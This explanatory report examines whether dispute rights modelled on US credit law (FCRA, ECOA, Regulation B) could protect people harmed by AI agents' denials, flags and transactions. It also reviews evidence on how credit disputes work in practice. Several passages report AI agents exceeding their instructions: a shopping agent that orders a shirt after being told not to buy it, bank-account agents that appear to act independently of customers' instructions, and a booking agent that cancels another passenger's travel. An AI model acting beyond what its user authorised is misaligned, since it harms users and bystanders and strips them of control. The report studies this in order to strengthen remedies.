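# Dispute and correction rights for people harmed by AI agents' decisions

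## What does it mean to dispute a decision made by an AI agent?

A right to dispute lets someone harmed by a decision demand that the decision-maker review it, and requires the decision-maker to answer. The familiar model is consumer credit in the United States. When a lender turns someone down because of a credit report, the law gives that person a notice, access to the file and a way to have errors corrected. AI systems now turn people down too, and they also block bank accounts and spend money, often without a person's approval. It is an open question whether rights written for credit files could protect the people these systems harm.

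### Agents, users, deployers and affected persons

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Its drafters deliberately left out such labels so that the law would not need a new definition each time the technology changed. Nannini and colleagues therefore describe agents by what they do. An agent breaks a goal into steps, calls on outside tools such as databases and web browsers, carries out the intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

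An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending, buying, blocking or deciding, without a person approving each step. A program that only gives a clerk a risk score is not an agent, but it becomes one if it is connected to the email system so that it sends the refusal itself. The features that matter most to a person with a grievance are that no one has to approve each step and that the agent's actions have effects outside the system.

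*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, defines an AI agent broadly, as any system that takes in data, makes decisions and carries out actions, whether or not it runs on a large language model. An older fraud filter that freezes accounts by itself would qualify. The DRCF also ranks systems by autonomy, from a simple "tool" to an "autonomous actor". An "operator", in the middle of the scale, handles a limited workflow from end to end once someone authorises it, such as submitting an expense claim. A system needs no more autonomy than that to reject an application or pay for a ticket.

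The *user* is the person on whose behalf an AI agent acts. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI agent to make its own decisions or offers one to customers. An *affected person* is anyone the agent's action harms, whether or not they use the agent or know about it. A letting company that screens applicants with an agent is a deployer acting for itself. A firm that offers a shopping agent is also a deployer, and its customers are the users.

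Besides the deployer, one company may have built the agent and another may have trained the underlying model. Nannini and colleagues note that EU law gives each of them separate obligations. Responsibility is then split between firms that each control part of the system, which the DRCF calls the "many hands problem". An affected person can rarely identify any firm other than the deployer, and this is a practical reason for disputes to start there.

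### Denying, flagging and transacting

An agent can harm someone by denying them something, flagging them as suspicious, or transacting in a way they did not want. The following cases, one for each kind of harm, are invented.

- A tenant applies to rent a flat. The letting company's screening agent searches for her name, reads an eviction record that belongs to someone else, and emails her a refusal. Another applicant takes the flat that week.
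- A bank customer pays a builder a larger sum than he usually sends anyone. The payment is genuine, but the bank's fraud agent judges it suspicious and freezes his whole account. His rent payment fails.
- A traveller asks her shopping agent to buy a refundable ticket for Friday. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for Saturday and charges her stored card.

Denial is the harm most like a refused loan. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs, rank candidates and draft rejection emails, and customer service agents that process refunds. The DRCF warns that customers may struggle to contest an agent's refusal of a refund. Someone in the tenant's position at least knows she was refused, though she may not know that an agent made the decision. She has lost an opportunity, which may have gone to someone else by the time she can answer the charge against her.

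Flags are harder to judge, because a mistaken flag can come from a system that works as its owner intends. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints between consumers and financial firms, considered one such case in its decision *DRN-6048841*. A Kroo Bank customer complained that an automated security system had flagged a payment on 1 October 2025. He said it was a regular payment to another account in his own name. The bank restricted his whole account from 3.20am until 5.07pm, and he had to make eleven payments by hand. Kroo gave him £40 as a goodwill gesture.

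The ombudsman agreed that the flag was wrong and still rejected the complaint. He reasoned that no security system is entirely reliable and that a bank must decide how much risk to accept, because too many flags annoy customers and too few leave the bank refunding fraudulent payments. Kroo's terms allowed it to restrict an account it reasonably suspected of misuse, and the flag gave it grounds for suspicion. So a decision can be mistaken without being wrongful, and any dispute right has to specify whether a person must show that the decision was mistaken or that it was wrongful. Under the ombudsman's approach, the invented bank customer might well lose if his bank lifted the freeze the same day.

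When an agent makes a transaction, the money has already been spent by the time the user disputes it. Luitel, in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders the shirt anyway. This can happen because the user may have given an application general permission to use a shopping account weeks earlier, and that permission may still allow checkout. The retailer receives a valid credential and fills the order without seeing the instruction not to buy, which stays with the company that provides the agent.

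Banks already face a version of this problem. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that large US banks have found outside AI agents operating in customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed the agent's actions. Mills relied on unnamed sources, some of whom described agents that appeared to act independently of their instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no "rogue" agents on its platforms.

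Retailers have begun to set out in advance who bears the risk of an agent's mistakes. Tech Newsday reported in *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* that the US retailer does not guarantee its shopping agent "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances". Target expects customers to review everything the agent does. If the agent orders the wrong item, the purchase stands, although the customer can use the ordinary returns policy. That is a decent remedy for a wrong shirt, but it would do little for the traveller, who cannot return the ticket.

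### Where the harmed person stands

What a person can demand depends on the kind of harm and, to a large extent, on their relationship to the agent. The traveller is the agent's *user* because she gave it the instruction and has a contract with the company that offers it. The tenant and the bank customer are *subjects* of a decision because an agent working for someone else judged them. The bank customer has a contract with his bank, but he did not instruct its fraud agent and cannot inspect what it did.

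The remaining position is the *bystander*, who has no contract with the deployer and whom the agent may not have been assessing at all. Examples are the bank customer's landlord, who goes without the rent, and the traveller's friend, if the agent had booked a ticket for her as well.

Rules that give control to an AI agent's user do nothing for bystanders. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) illustrates this with a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The person who grants permission and the person who needs a remedy may be different people, and the second may not be told that an agent acted or have a reference number to ask about it. Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They found effects on third parties clearly visible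 in 30. Only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and obtain review, and it concerned the design of contestable AI in general rather than a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that their audit has limits. They chose the documents for their detail, and a single person did the main coding. Companies may also run complaint procedures that they do not describe in technical papers, but a bystander can only use a procedure that is visible from outside the company.

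### The parts of a dispute right

Contestation means arguing that a decision was wrong and should be reversed. It differs from recourse, which means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) both draw this distinction before giving more formal accounts of what a challenge requires. In the invented cases, advice to build up a better rental history doesn't help the tenant, because the eviction was never hers. Writing more careful instructions next time wouldn't change the traveller's Saturday ticket. Both people need contestation, and a right to it has eight parts.

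| Part | What it provides | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word that an agent acted, who answers for it and how to object | The person may never learn that there is anything to dispute |
| Reasons | The grounds for the decision | The person has to guess what to argue against |
| Access to the data | The information the agent read and the record of what it did | Only the deployer can find the error |
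| Correction | A change to false information where it is stored | The same error causes the next refusal |
| Review | A fresh look by someone with power to change the outcome | The decision stands even after the facts change |
| Remedy | Reversal, refund or compensation | The person proves the mistake and still bears the loss |
| Deadline | A date by which the answer must come | The deployer can win by waiting |
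| Burden of proof | A rule on who must prove what | Nobody knows who wins when the evidence is unclear |

Others divide the subject differently. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for impartial reconsideration on defined timelines, an explanation and a remedy. It also says people must know they can contest a decision and find it easy to file a challenge. Shi and DiFranzo follow an action through seven stages, from the permission behind it to contestation. Their path includes checkpoints where someone can stop the agent before it causes harm. A good checkpoint would have prevented the traveller's dispute.

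A person disputing an agent's decision needs access to information from its *action record*, the stored account of what the agent was told, what it read, what it did and under whose authority. Developers already keep much of this information. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 37 documents clearly described logs or similar traces, while two clearly described a way to undo or repair an agent's effects. But developers keep logs to find software faults, so a person who is handed a log may see every step without learning which policy allowed it or who can reverse it. Logs may also contain other people's private information, so Shi and DiFranzo propose showing an affected person only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the organisation responsible and the available remedy.

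Deployers have reasons to disclose less than that. Huang and Grote observe that recourse assumes cooperation, with the person accepting the decision and asking how to improve. Contestation is adversarial, and an organisation that helps someone find its error may also help them prove that it is liable. An access right that lets the deployer choose what to disclose is therefore weak when the deployer has made a serious mistake.

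The tenant's case shows why correction and review, which are easily confused, need to be separated. Freiesleben and colleagues treat incorrect information about a person as a ground for reversal if the correct information would have produced a different decision, a test the tenant can meet. But removing the eviction from her file will not reopen her application unless somebody also has a duty to decide it again. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023), a report on tenant screening in the United States, separately examines what landlords do when an applicant disputes information while the application is pending and what happens after a tenant gets a report corrected.

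A right to correct data would, on its own, help only the tenant, because in the other two cases there may be no wrong data. The bank's data about its customer's payment to the builder is accurate, but the fraud agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. The action record may contain the traveller's exact instruction and an accurate entry for the wrong ticket.

How long a dispute takes can matter as much as its outcome. *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports on Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn says that Bank of America closed his account with about $50,000 in it and that he still couldn't get the money 18 months later. He is suing to get it back. Whether a person or a program made the decision, a freeze that long can do as much damage as a final refusal, even if the bank never issues one. Deployers also need to keep records for a minimum period, because if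 they delete their logs after a month, people can't effectively dispute a decision after that.

The burden of proof may decide more disputes than any other part, because the evidence is spread across several companies. In Luitel's example, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task the user set. A user who must prove that she never authorised the purchase therefore needs evidence that no single company holds.

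Huang and Grote leave it to the person who objects to detect the error, but they think a review should require weaker evidence than overturning the decision. To get a review, the person would only have to show a serious possibility of error. The tenant could do that by proving that she never lived at the address on the eviction record. She could not show how the agent matched the record to her, because the letting company has that information and she does not.

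## How do credit laws let people learn of errors and correct them?

US credit law lets the tenant dispute a false record without having to show how it influenced the decision. If the letting company relied on a consumer report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires the company to tell her who supplied it, and the supplier must then check whatever she disputes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone.

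Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) in 1970 after years of complaints about secret files. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), describes files that confused one person with another, or noted that someone had been sued for non-payment but not how the case ended. Investigators collected gossip from neighbours and sometimes made things up. People had no right to see their own files. The Act now covers the large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and smaller companies that report on tenants and job applicants. The Act's term for all of them is "consumer reporting agencies", shortened here to "bureaus".

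### The notice after a refusal

Section 1681m of title 15 of the U.S. Code requires whoever makes an adverse decision, such as a lender, landlord or insurer, to send an adverse action notice if information in a consumer report played any part in the decision. The statute's broad definition of adverse action, which Access Reports reproduces, includes refusing credit, cancelling someone's insurance or charging more for it, and any employment decision that harms a current or prospective employee.

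The notice must identify the bureau and give its contact details. It must also tell the person that they can dispute anything in the report and get a free copy if they ask within 60 days. A decision-maker that used a credit score must give the person the score and the main factors that lowered it. A lender must generally give a similar notice if, because of a consumer report, it approves someone on much worse terms than many of its other customers get.

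Every adverse action notice must also state that the bureau didn't make the decision and cannot explain it. NCLC (2026), a letter from the National Consumer Law Center to members of the House Financial Services Committee, points out that the FCRA doesn't require the decision-maker to give reasons either, or to identify the item that caused the refusal. If a landlord rejects a tenant because of an eviction, the notice can lawfully leave the eviction out, and the tenant has to order her report, find the eviction and guess that it was the cause.

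Section 1681m has a weaker rule for information that doesn't come from a credit bureau. If a lender refuses a personal loan because of something a former landlord told it, the lender must tell the applicant that they can ask for the reasons in writing within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender must disclose "the nature of the information", but it doesn't have to check whether the information is true. The rule covers only credit for personal, family or household purposes, so a landlord who rejects a rental applicant because of the same information has no equivalent duty under it.

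### Employers must show the report first

Employers have to act earlier than lenders and landlords. Section 1681b of the U.S. Code, *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*, normally requires an employer to tell an applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and to get written permission. If the employer intends to reject the applicant because of the report, it must first send them a copy and a written description of their rights. It sends the ordinary notice once it has decided.

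Notice before a rejection gives an applicant the chance to dispute an error, such as a conviction that isn't theirs, while the job is still open. It is unclear how much this helps, because the statute doesn't specify how long the employer must wait or require it to hold the job while a bureau investigates. EPIC warns that applicants who learn of an error after a rejection may lose the job before they can correct it. Some transport employers that deal with applicants only remotely don't have to give the earlier notice and can instead notify the applicant within three business days after a rejection.

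Another provision, section 1681k, applies to bureaus that give employers damaging public records, such as arrests or court judgments. A bureau can comply by telling the applicant that it is reporting the record, and to whom, or by keeping strict procedures to ensure that such records are complete and up to date. A bureau that chooses strict procedures doesn't have to contact the applicant.

### A dispute from start to finish

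Suppose a borrower is denied a car loan because her credit report lists an unpaid credit card that belongs to a stranger with the same name. The bank that issued the card is the furnisher, the company that supplied the information to the credit bureau. The borrower receives the notice, orders her free report, sees the card and writes to the bureau. The main deadlines are in title 15 of the U.S. Code.

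| Step | Time limit | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower asks for her free report | 60 days after she receives the notice | 1681j(b) |
| The bureau tells the furnisher about the dispute | 5 business days after receiving it | 1681i(a)(2) |
| The bureau finishes investigating | 30 days after receiving the dispute, or 45 in some cases | 1681i(a)(1) |
| The bureau sends her the result | 5 business days after it finishes | 1681i(a)(6) |
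| The bureau describes how it investigated, if she asks | 15 days after her request | 1681i(a)(7) |

An answer can therefore take about five weeks, or more than seven if the investigation runs to 45 days. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, section 1681i, the bureau gets the extra 15 days only if the borrower sends it more relevant information during the first 30. It can't use the extension if it finds within those 30 days that the item is wrong or can't be verified. Section 1681j also allows 45 days for a dispute that follows the free report everyone can request once a year. A borrower who disputes the report she gets after a refusal keeps the 30-day limit, because that report comes under a different subsection.

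The investigation is free for the consumer, and the credit bureau must consider all the relevant information she sends. The bureau can stop early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is frivolous or that she hasn't provided enough information to investigate. It then has five business days to tell her why it stopped and what information it still needs.

When the bureau contacts the card issuer, it must pass on all the relevant information it received from the borrower. Section 1681s-2 then requires the issuer to investigate, review that information and report back before the bureau's own deadline. If the issuer finds that the item is wrong, it must also tell the other nationwide bureaus to which it supplied the item. The nationwide bureaus must run an automated system for passing on these corrections, so that the borrower doesn't have to dispute the same error with each bureau.

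The bureau must correct or delete any item that is inaccurate, incomplete or *cannot be verified*. The last of these rules is the most generous in the procedure, because missing evidence counts against the party that supplied the information. If the card issuer has lost its records or doesn't reply, the borrower doesn't have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else. The rule helps her much less if the issuer replies that its records match, because the bureau may then treat the card as verified. Whether bureaus look beyond that reply is a question of how well the system works in practice.

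The result letter must include a copy of her revised report and tell her that she can ask how the bureau investigated and which furnishers it contacted. If the bureau has deleted the card, she can have it inform anyone she names who received the report in the previous six months, or two years for an employer. If the card stays, she can add a statement to her file, which the bureau may limit to 100 words if it helps her write it. Future reports that contain the card must then note that she disputes it and include her statement or a summary, and the lender decides whom to believe.

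Deleted items sometimes return, for instance when a furnisher sends its next batch of data. Section 1681i therefore requires bureaus to maintain reasonable procedures to keep them out. A bureau can put an item back only if the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate, and it must tell the borrower in writing within five business days of doing so. Congress added this rule to the 1970 Act in 1996, along with the detailed timetable.

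The Act also lets a borrower dispute an error with a company that resells other bureaus' information, even if that is the only company she knows about. The reseller has five business days after receiving the dispute to work out whether it caused the error. If it did, it must correct or delete the item within 20 days of receiving the dispute. If it didn't, it must send the dispute to the bureau that supplied the information and later pass the bureau's answer back to the borrower.

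### Suing when the procedure fails

The Financial Ombudsman Service's Kroo decision depended on the difference between a mistaken decision and a wrongful one. The FCRA uses both standards, for different purposes. The borrower can get the card deleted because it isn't hers, even if nobody was at fault. To get money, she must show that a company broke one of its duties. Section 1681e of the U.S. Code requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so a bureau with reasonable procedures can publish an error without owing her anything.

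If a company wilfully violates the Fair Credit Reporting Act, section 1681n lets a consumer recover either her actual losses or between $100 and $1,000. The court can add punitive damages, and the company pays her legal costs if she wins. The $100 to $1,000 option helps people who can prove a violation but not the amount they lost. For negligent violations, section 1681o allows only actual losses and legal costs.

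Her rights against the card issuer are narrower. Furnishers such as the issuer have a general duty not to report information they know is wrong, but individuals cannot sue them for breaking it. She can sue the issuer over a poor investigation, but only after the bureau has passed on her dispute. Complaining directly to the issuer may get the error fixed, but it doesn't give her the right to sue under the Act. People who don't know this can easily lose that right by writing to the issuer instead of the bureau.

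The adverse action notice has the weakest private enforcement of all. In 2003, Congress amended section 1681m to exempt failures to comply with "this section" from the damages provisions. NCLC reports that many courts read "this section" to mean all of section 1681m, including the basic duty to notify someone of a refusal. In those courts, a person who never received a notice cannot sue over that failure and has to rely on a regulator. Violations don't seem rare. According to NCLC, the Federal Reserve Board listed missing or defective notices among the top consumer compliance violations of 2022 at the banks it examines.

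### The duty to give specific reasons

The ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and requiring them to give reasons makes discrimination harder to hide. The detailed requirements are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

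A lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, and cannot just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the age of the applicant's car counted against them, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. If a person made the decision, the reasons must come from what that person reviewed. If an applicant passed an automated score and then failed a manual review, the reasons must come from the manual review.

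Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so applicants have to infer it. For example, a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

Complying with the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), or vice versa. A lender that discloses its use of a credit report, or the factors that lowered a credit score, must still give its own reasons for refusing. The ECOA's requirements apply only to creditors, while the FCRA's notice duty applies to "any person" who takes adverse action based on a consumer report (CFPB circular, Federal Register, 2024). So a borrower refused a car loan because of a credit report is told both the source of the information and the reasons, while a tenant refused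 because of a screening report is told only the source.

### What the CFPB said about algorithms

Regulation B's examples suit lenders that add up points for a few familiar factors. The CFPB addressed newer systems in two circulars interpreting existing law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the view that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing someone, even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. It rejected the excuse that a lender's technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted by NCLC). In practice, this meant lenders could not lawfully refuse people using a model whose refusals they couldn't explain.

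The CFPB publishes a sample refusal letter with a checklist of common reasons, such as "Credit application incomplete". A lender using thousands of data points could tick whichever box came closest. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB said that the samples were only illustrations and might not suit every case. It added that specific reasons mattered most with complex algorithms, because applicants might not expect a lender to use data from outside their application or credit file. For example, if a model marked an applicant down for where they shop, the applicant would not learn this from a ticked box about credit references.

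Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It withdrew 67 documents that day, by the count in NCLC (2025), an article for consumer lawyers. The others included a circular on how to investigate credit disputes and an advisory opinion on matching records to people by name alone, the kind of error that put a stranger's eviction in the tenant's application.

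The rules that the circulars interpreted are still in force. As of late August 2026, the official commentary still required accurate, specific reasons drawn from the factors actually scored, with no exception for complex models. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the new rule states that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact, meaning practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC lists the same three changes and gives an effective date of 21 July 2026. None of these changes alters the duty to give reasons.

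NCLC maintains that the 2025 withdrawal had nothing to do with the circulars' merits and that their reasoning is still sound. The text of Regulation B seems to support that reasoning, since it requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, and a lender that doesn't know them can hardly comply. But lenders no longer have a clear warning from their regulator, and an applicant who challenges a vague notice must now persuade a court without one. The April rule also makes reasons less useful to some applicants, because someone who learns that a neutral factor led to the refusal can no longer rely on Regulation B to argue that the factor unfairly excludes a protected group.

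### What the procedure takes for granted

The FCRA gives people a way to correct data but not the decisions based on it. Once the bureau deletes the stranger's credit card from her file, the borrower can ask it to inform the lender, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application. She has to apply again, perhaps at a higher interest rate. If the data was right but the lender drew a foolish conclusion from it, she has nothing to dispute. For the same reason, the FCRA wouldn't help the bank customer with the frozen account.

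Lenders in the Farm Credit System, a national network that lends to farmers, already have to go further. Their refusal letters must give specific reasons and tell applicants that they can request a review of the decision itself within 30 days, under a federal regulation (12 CFR 617.7300) reproduced on the legal reference site LegalFix. A right to have a judgement reconsidered is therefore possible in lending, though most borrowers don't have one.

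Both statutes also depend on people being able to identify a decision and the organisation that made it. Regulation B keeps this possible when a broker sends one application to several lenders. If they all refuse, a single notice can cover them, but it must name each lender. The FCRA also depends on a report from an identifiable bureau that keeps a file it can copy and correct. Section 1681m(a) doesn't require a notice if there is no consumer report.

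People can legally dispute an item in their file at any time, even if no one has refused them. Most need the notice, though, to learn that a report counted against them and which of the many bureaus supplied it. A landlord who reads a false eviction in a bureau's report owes the tenant a notice, but a landlord whose AI agent finds the same record through a web search may not owe one. NCLC wants Congress to require notices with reasons for major housing and financial decisions even when no consumer report was involved, and to let people sue when a notice doesn't arrive.

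## Does the credit dispute system correct errors in practice?

The dispute system corrects many errors, but it can fail badly when a furnisher insists its records are right. Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, spent nearly a year trying to remove a $240,000 student loan from her credit reports. The debt belonged to her ex-husband and cut her credit score by roughly 85 points, according to the news organisation ProPublica (2026). She disputed it twice with the three national bureaus and then complained to the CFPB. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt, and none addressed the documents she had sent. In December 2025 she disputed it again and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she didn't owe the money. TransUnion replied by postcard that it didn't believe the dispute came from her. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026.

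It is hard to know how common such cases are, because the most careful study of credit report errors uses disputes from 2011, and current figures depend on how the bureaus classify their own responses to disputes.

### The FTC's accuracy studies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, published the first nationally representative study of credit report errors in 2012. Its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015) covers that study and a smaller follow-up.

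Pilot studies had shown that people with low credit scores were less likely to take part and more likely to have errors in their files. The researchers therefore sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25. In the main study, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from all three national bureaus by phone with a trained helper. If someone spotted a possible error in information that affects credit scores, the helper drafted a dispute letter for them to sign and mail. Nothing in the letter identified it as part of a study. After at least eight weeks, the researchers obtained new reports and compared them with the old ones.

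| Outcome | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one item | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed | 206 | 21% |
| Had a different credit score afterwards | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

Nearly four in five of the 262 people who disputed something got a change, but only 97 got everything they asked for. Another 109 got part of it, and 56 got nothing. The bureaus changed 864 of the 1,561 disputed entries whose outcome the researchers knew, or 55%.

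More than half of the 129 people had small score changes of fewer than 20 points, and nine people's scores fell. The changes mattered more for the 52 people who moved to a better risk tier, because lenders might have offered them cheaper car loans. If the same share of the full sample applied to the roughly 200 million people with files at the bureaus, about ten million would move to a better tier.

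A year later, the researchers interviewed 121 of the 179 people who still had an unchanged item. Only 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct. The other 84 still believed that at least one item was wrong, but 42 of them didn't plan to keep disputing. Those 42 most often said that the error was unimportant or that they weren't interested in pursuing it. Others cited a lack of time or little hope of success.

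Of the 121 people, 49 also said the bureau hadn't notified them of the result, and about half of the 56 who remembered a notice said it gave no explanation. The FTC acknowledges that some of the 49 may have forgotten the notice or thrown it away as junk mail. Even so, a letter that people don't notice or understand gives them little help in deciding whether to continue.

Corrections tended to last. The researchers obtained new reports for 202 people whose files had changed and found only two cases in which a deleted item had returned. One man had persuaded a bureau to delete a debt collection account, which would have raised his score from 576 to 607. The account came back with a larger balance, which cancelled the gain. He said nobody had told him it was back, and he didn't plan to dispute it again because he thought disputing was a waste of time.

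Neither study can show how many credit reports were actually wrong. The researchers treated an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the item, but bureaus must also delete items they can't verify, and some of those may be accurate. The researchers also didn't independently check the items that bureaus left unchanged. Consumers make mistakes too. Of the 51 people the researchers reached who had said an account wasn't theirs, 14 now thought it was or might be.

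The success rate may also overstate how well the system usually works, because most people have to find errors and write disputes without a trained helper. The study covered only the three national credit bureaus, so it did not measure the error rate of tenant-screening reports, such as the one that might contain a stranger's eviction.

### Two accounts of the 2025 complaints

More recent evidence comes from complaints to the CFPB, which forwards them to the companies concerned. These complaints are separate from disputes with a bureau, but many people complain because a dispute has failed. The FCRA requires the national bureaus to review complaints from people who appear to have already disputed an item.

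The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025, or 88% of all its complaints, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That was 3,654% more than in 2019. The number of people who complained is smaller, because someone with one error can complain about three bureaus and a furnisher in a single session.

ProPublica analysed how often each bureau closed complaints in the consumer's favour, usually by changing a report. Experian did so for nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began falling in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax showed no similar decline.

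The CFPB's figures are more favourable. The agency reports that the three bureaus closed more than 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025.

Both accounts can be true, because the CFPB counted closures with relief while ProPublica calculated each bureau's rate of relief. Closures with relief rose by about 60%, but complaints to the CFPB roughly doubled. The CFPB received about 5.1 million complaints about the three bureaus in 2025, so 2.1 million closures with relief implies a combined rate of about 41%. The 2024 rate must have been higher. The CFPB received 3.2 million complaints that year, which would also give a rate of about 41% if all of them had concerned the three bureaus, but many concerned other companies. If the bureaus' share of complaints was the same as in 2025, their 2024 rate was a little over half.

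So more people got relief in 2025, but a smaller share of those who complained did. Experian's share was so low that nearly all of the 2.1 million closures must have come from Equifax and TransUnion.

The figures can't show whether Experian corrected fewer errors or just classified its responses differently. Companies choose their own categories, and the CFPB found that they had used different definitions of non-monetary relief. The most common mistake CFPB staff found was recording a response as an explanation when the consumer had received relief. Experian may therefore have corrected more errors than its 1% suggests.

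The bureaus probably also used different tests for what counted as an earlier dispute. About 90% of people who complained about each bureau said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) compares this with the bureaus' own records from 2024 to mid-2025. Experian generally confirmed an earlier dispute at least as often as consumers reported one, while Equifax confirmed one in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. Differences between the bureaus' customers are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

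The bureaus argue that many complaints are illegitimate. They blame credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge negative information even when it is accurate. The CFPB now largely agrees and also blames AI tools that generate complaints. Some of the growth in complaints probably comes from these sources, since credit reports are unlikely to have become nearly forty times less accurate in six years.

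But the bureaus don't seem to agree on which complaints are illegitimate. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, and one national bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, accounted for more than 90% of them. Either that bureau received far more fraudulent complaints than the others or it was much quicker to suspect fraud. According to ProPublica, the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' methods for spotting third-party complaints were too broad and led them to dismiss genuine ones.

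A large influx of illegitimate complaints also doesn't explain why Equifax's relief rate held up while Experian's fell sharply. Some real decline at Experian and TransUnion seems likely, but only a check of the underlying credit reports could show how large it was.

### Why bureaus accept the furnisher's answer

A bureau's customers are the lenders and other businesses that buy its reports. Many lenders are also furnishers, who supply data voluntarily, so a bureau that repeatedly challenges a bank's records risks annoying a company that provides both data and revenue. Consumers have no such influence, because they can't take their files elsewhere. Lenders do want accurate reports, since an error may lose them a good borrower. But they can tolerate a small share of mistakes across millions of files, even though a single mistake can stop someone like Sheppard from buying a home.

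The way bureaus pass on disputes also favours the furnisher. They use an electronic system called eOscar, which relies on standard codes to describe disputes. A code can show that a consumer denies owing a debt, but not that the debt belongs to her ex-husband or that the account manager has confirmed this. Supporting documents can show both. After the FTC's 2012 study, the bureaus' trade association told the FTC that a new version of eOscar gave lenders access to documents consumers had sent by post, and required lenders to look at them. By the end of 2013, consumers could also upload documents online.

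That change may not have solved the problem. The CFPB alleges in a lawsuit that Experian fails to send furnishers complete records of disputes. In May 2025, a federal judge found the allegation detailed enough to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Experian Must Face Biden-Era Suit Over Consumer Data Disputes* (2025).

Bureaus also employ few people to investigate. ProPublica reports that TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes about 38 million items in 2021, or about 222,000 items per worker. If each worked eight hours a day for 250 days, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. Software may have handled many of the items, but the workers could not have investigated more than a small fraction in any depth. TransUnion says it has since hired more staff but won't say how many.

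With so little time, the quickest way to close a dispute is to accept whatever the furnisher says. The CFPB alleges that Experian routinely does this, even when a response is "improbable or illogical on [its] face", as Fortune quotes the complaint. If so, the duty to delete unverifiable items rarely helps once a furnisher has replied, because a furnisher that checks a false record against its own copy will confirm it.

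### Does enforcement lead to more corrections?

Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center told ProPublica that bureaus make an effort only because of lawsuits and regulators. Events since 2021 give her claim some support. In 2021, all three bureaus mostly gave the CFPB administrative responses, which companies use when they say they can't act on a complaint. In 2022, the CFPB published a critical report and new guidance on poor investigations, and the bureaus began to address most complaints individually. Relief rates eventually reached about ten times their 2020 level.

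Russell Vought became acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in February 2025 and ordered staff to stop nearly all work. The agency froze investigations and dropped cases, and two credit bureaus granted relief less often later that year.

| Bureau | CFPB action over its handling of disputes | Complaints closed with relief |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax | Consent order since January 2025 | No decline like the other two |
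| Experian | Lawsuit since January 2025 | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 |
| TransUnion | Action approved in July 2024 but never brought | Rate roughly halved by October 2025 |

Equifax agreed to pay $15 million and to follow a consent order, a binding settlement that the CFPB can enforce. It promised to make disputes easier to submit online, to stop relying on faulty information from creditors and not to dismiss repeated disputes automatically. After a period to make the changes, it must comply for five years. The CFPB had approved a similar action against TransUnion, but settlement talks stopped soon after the change of administration.

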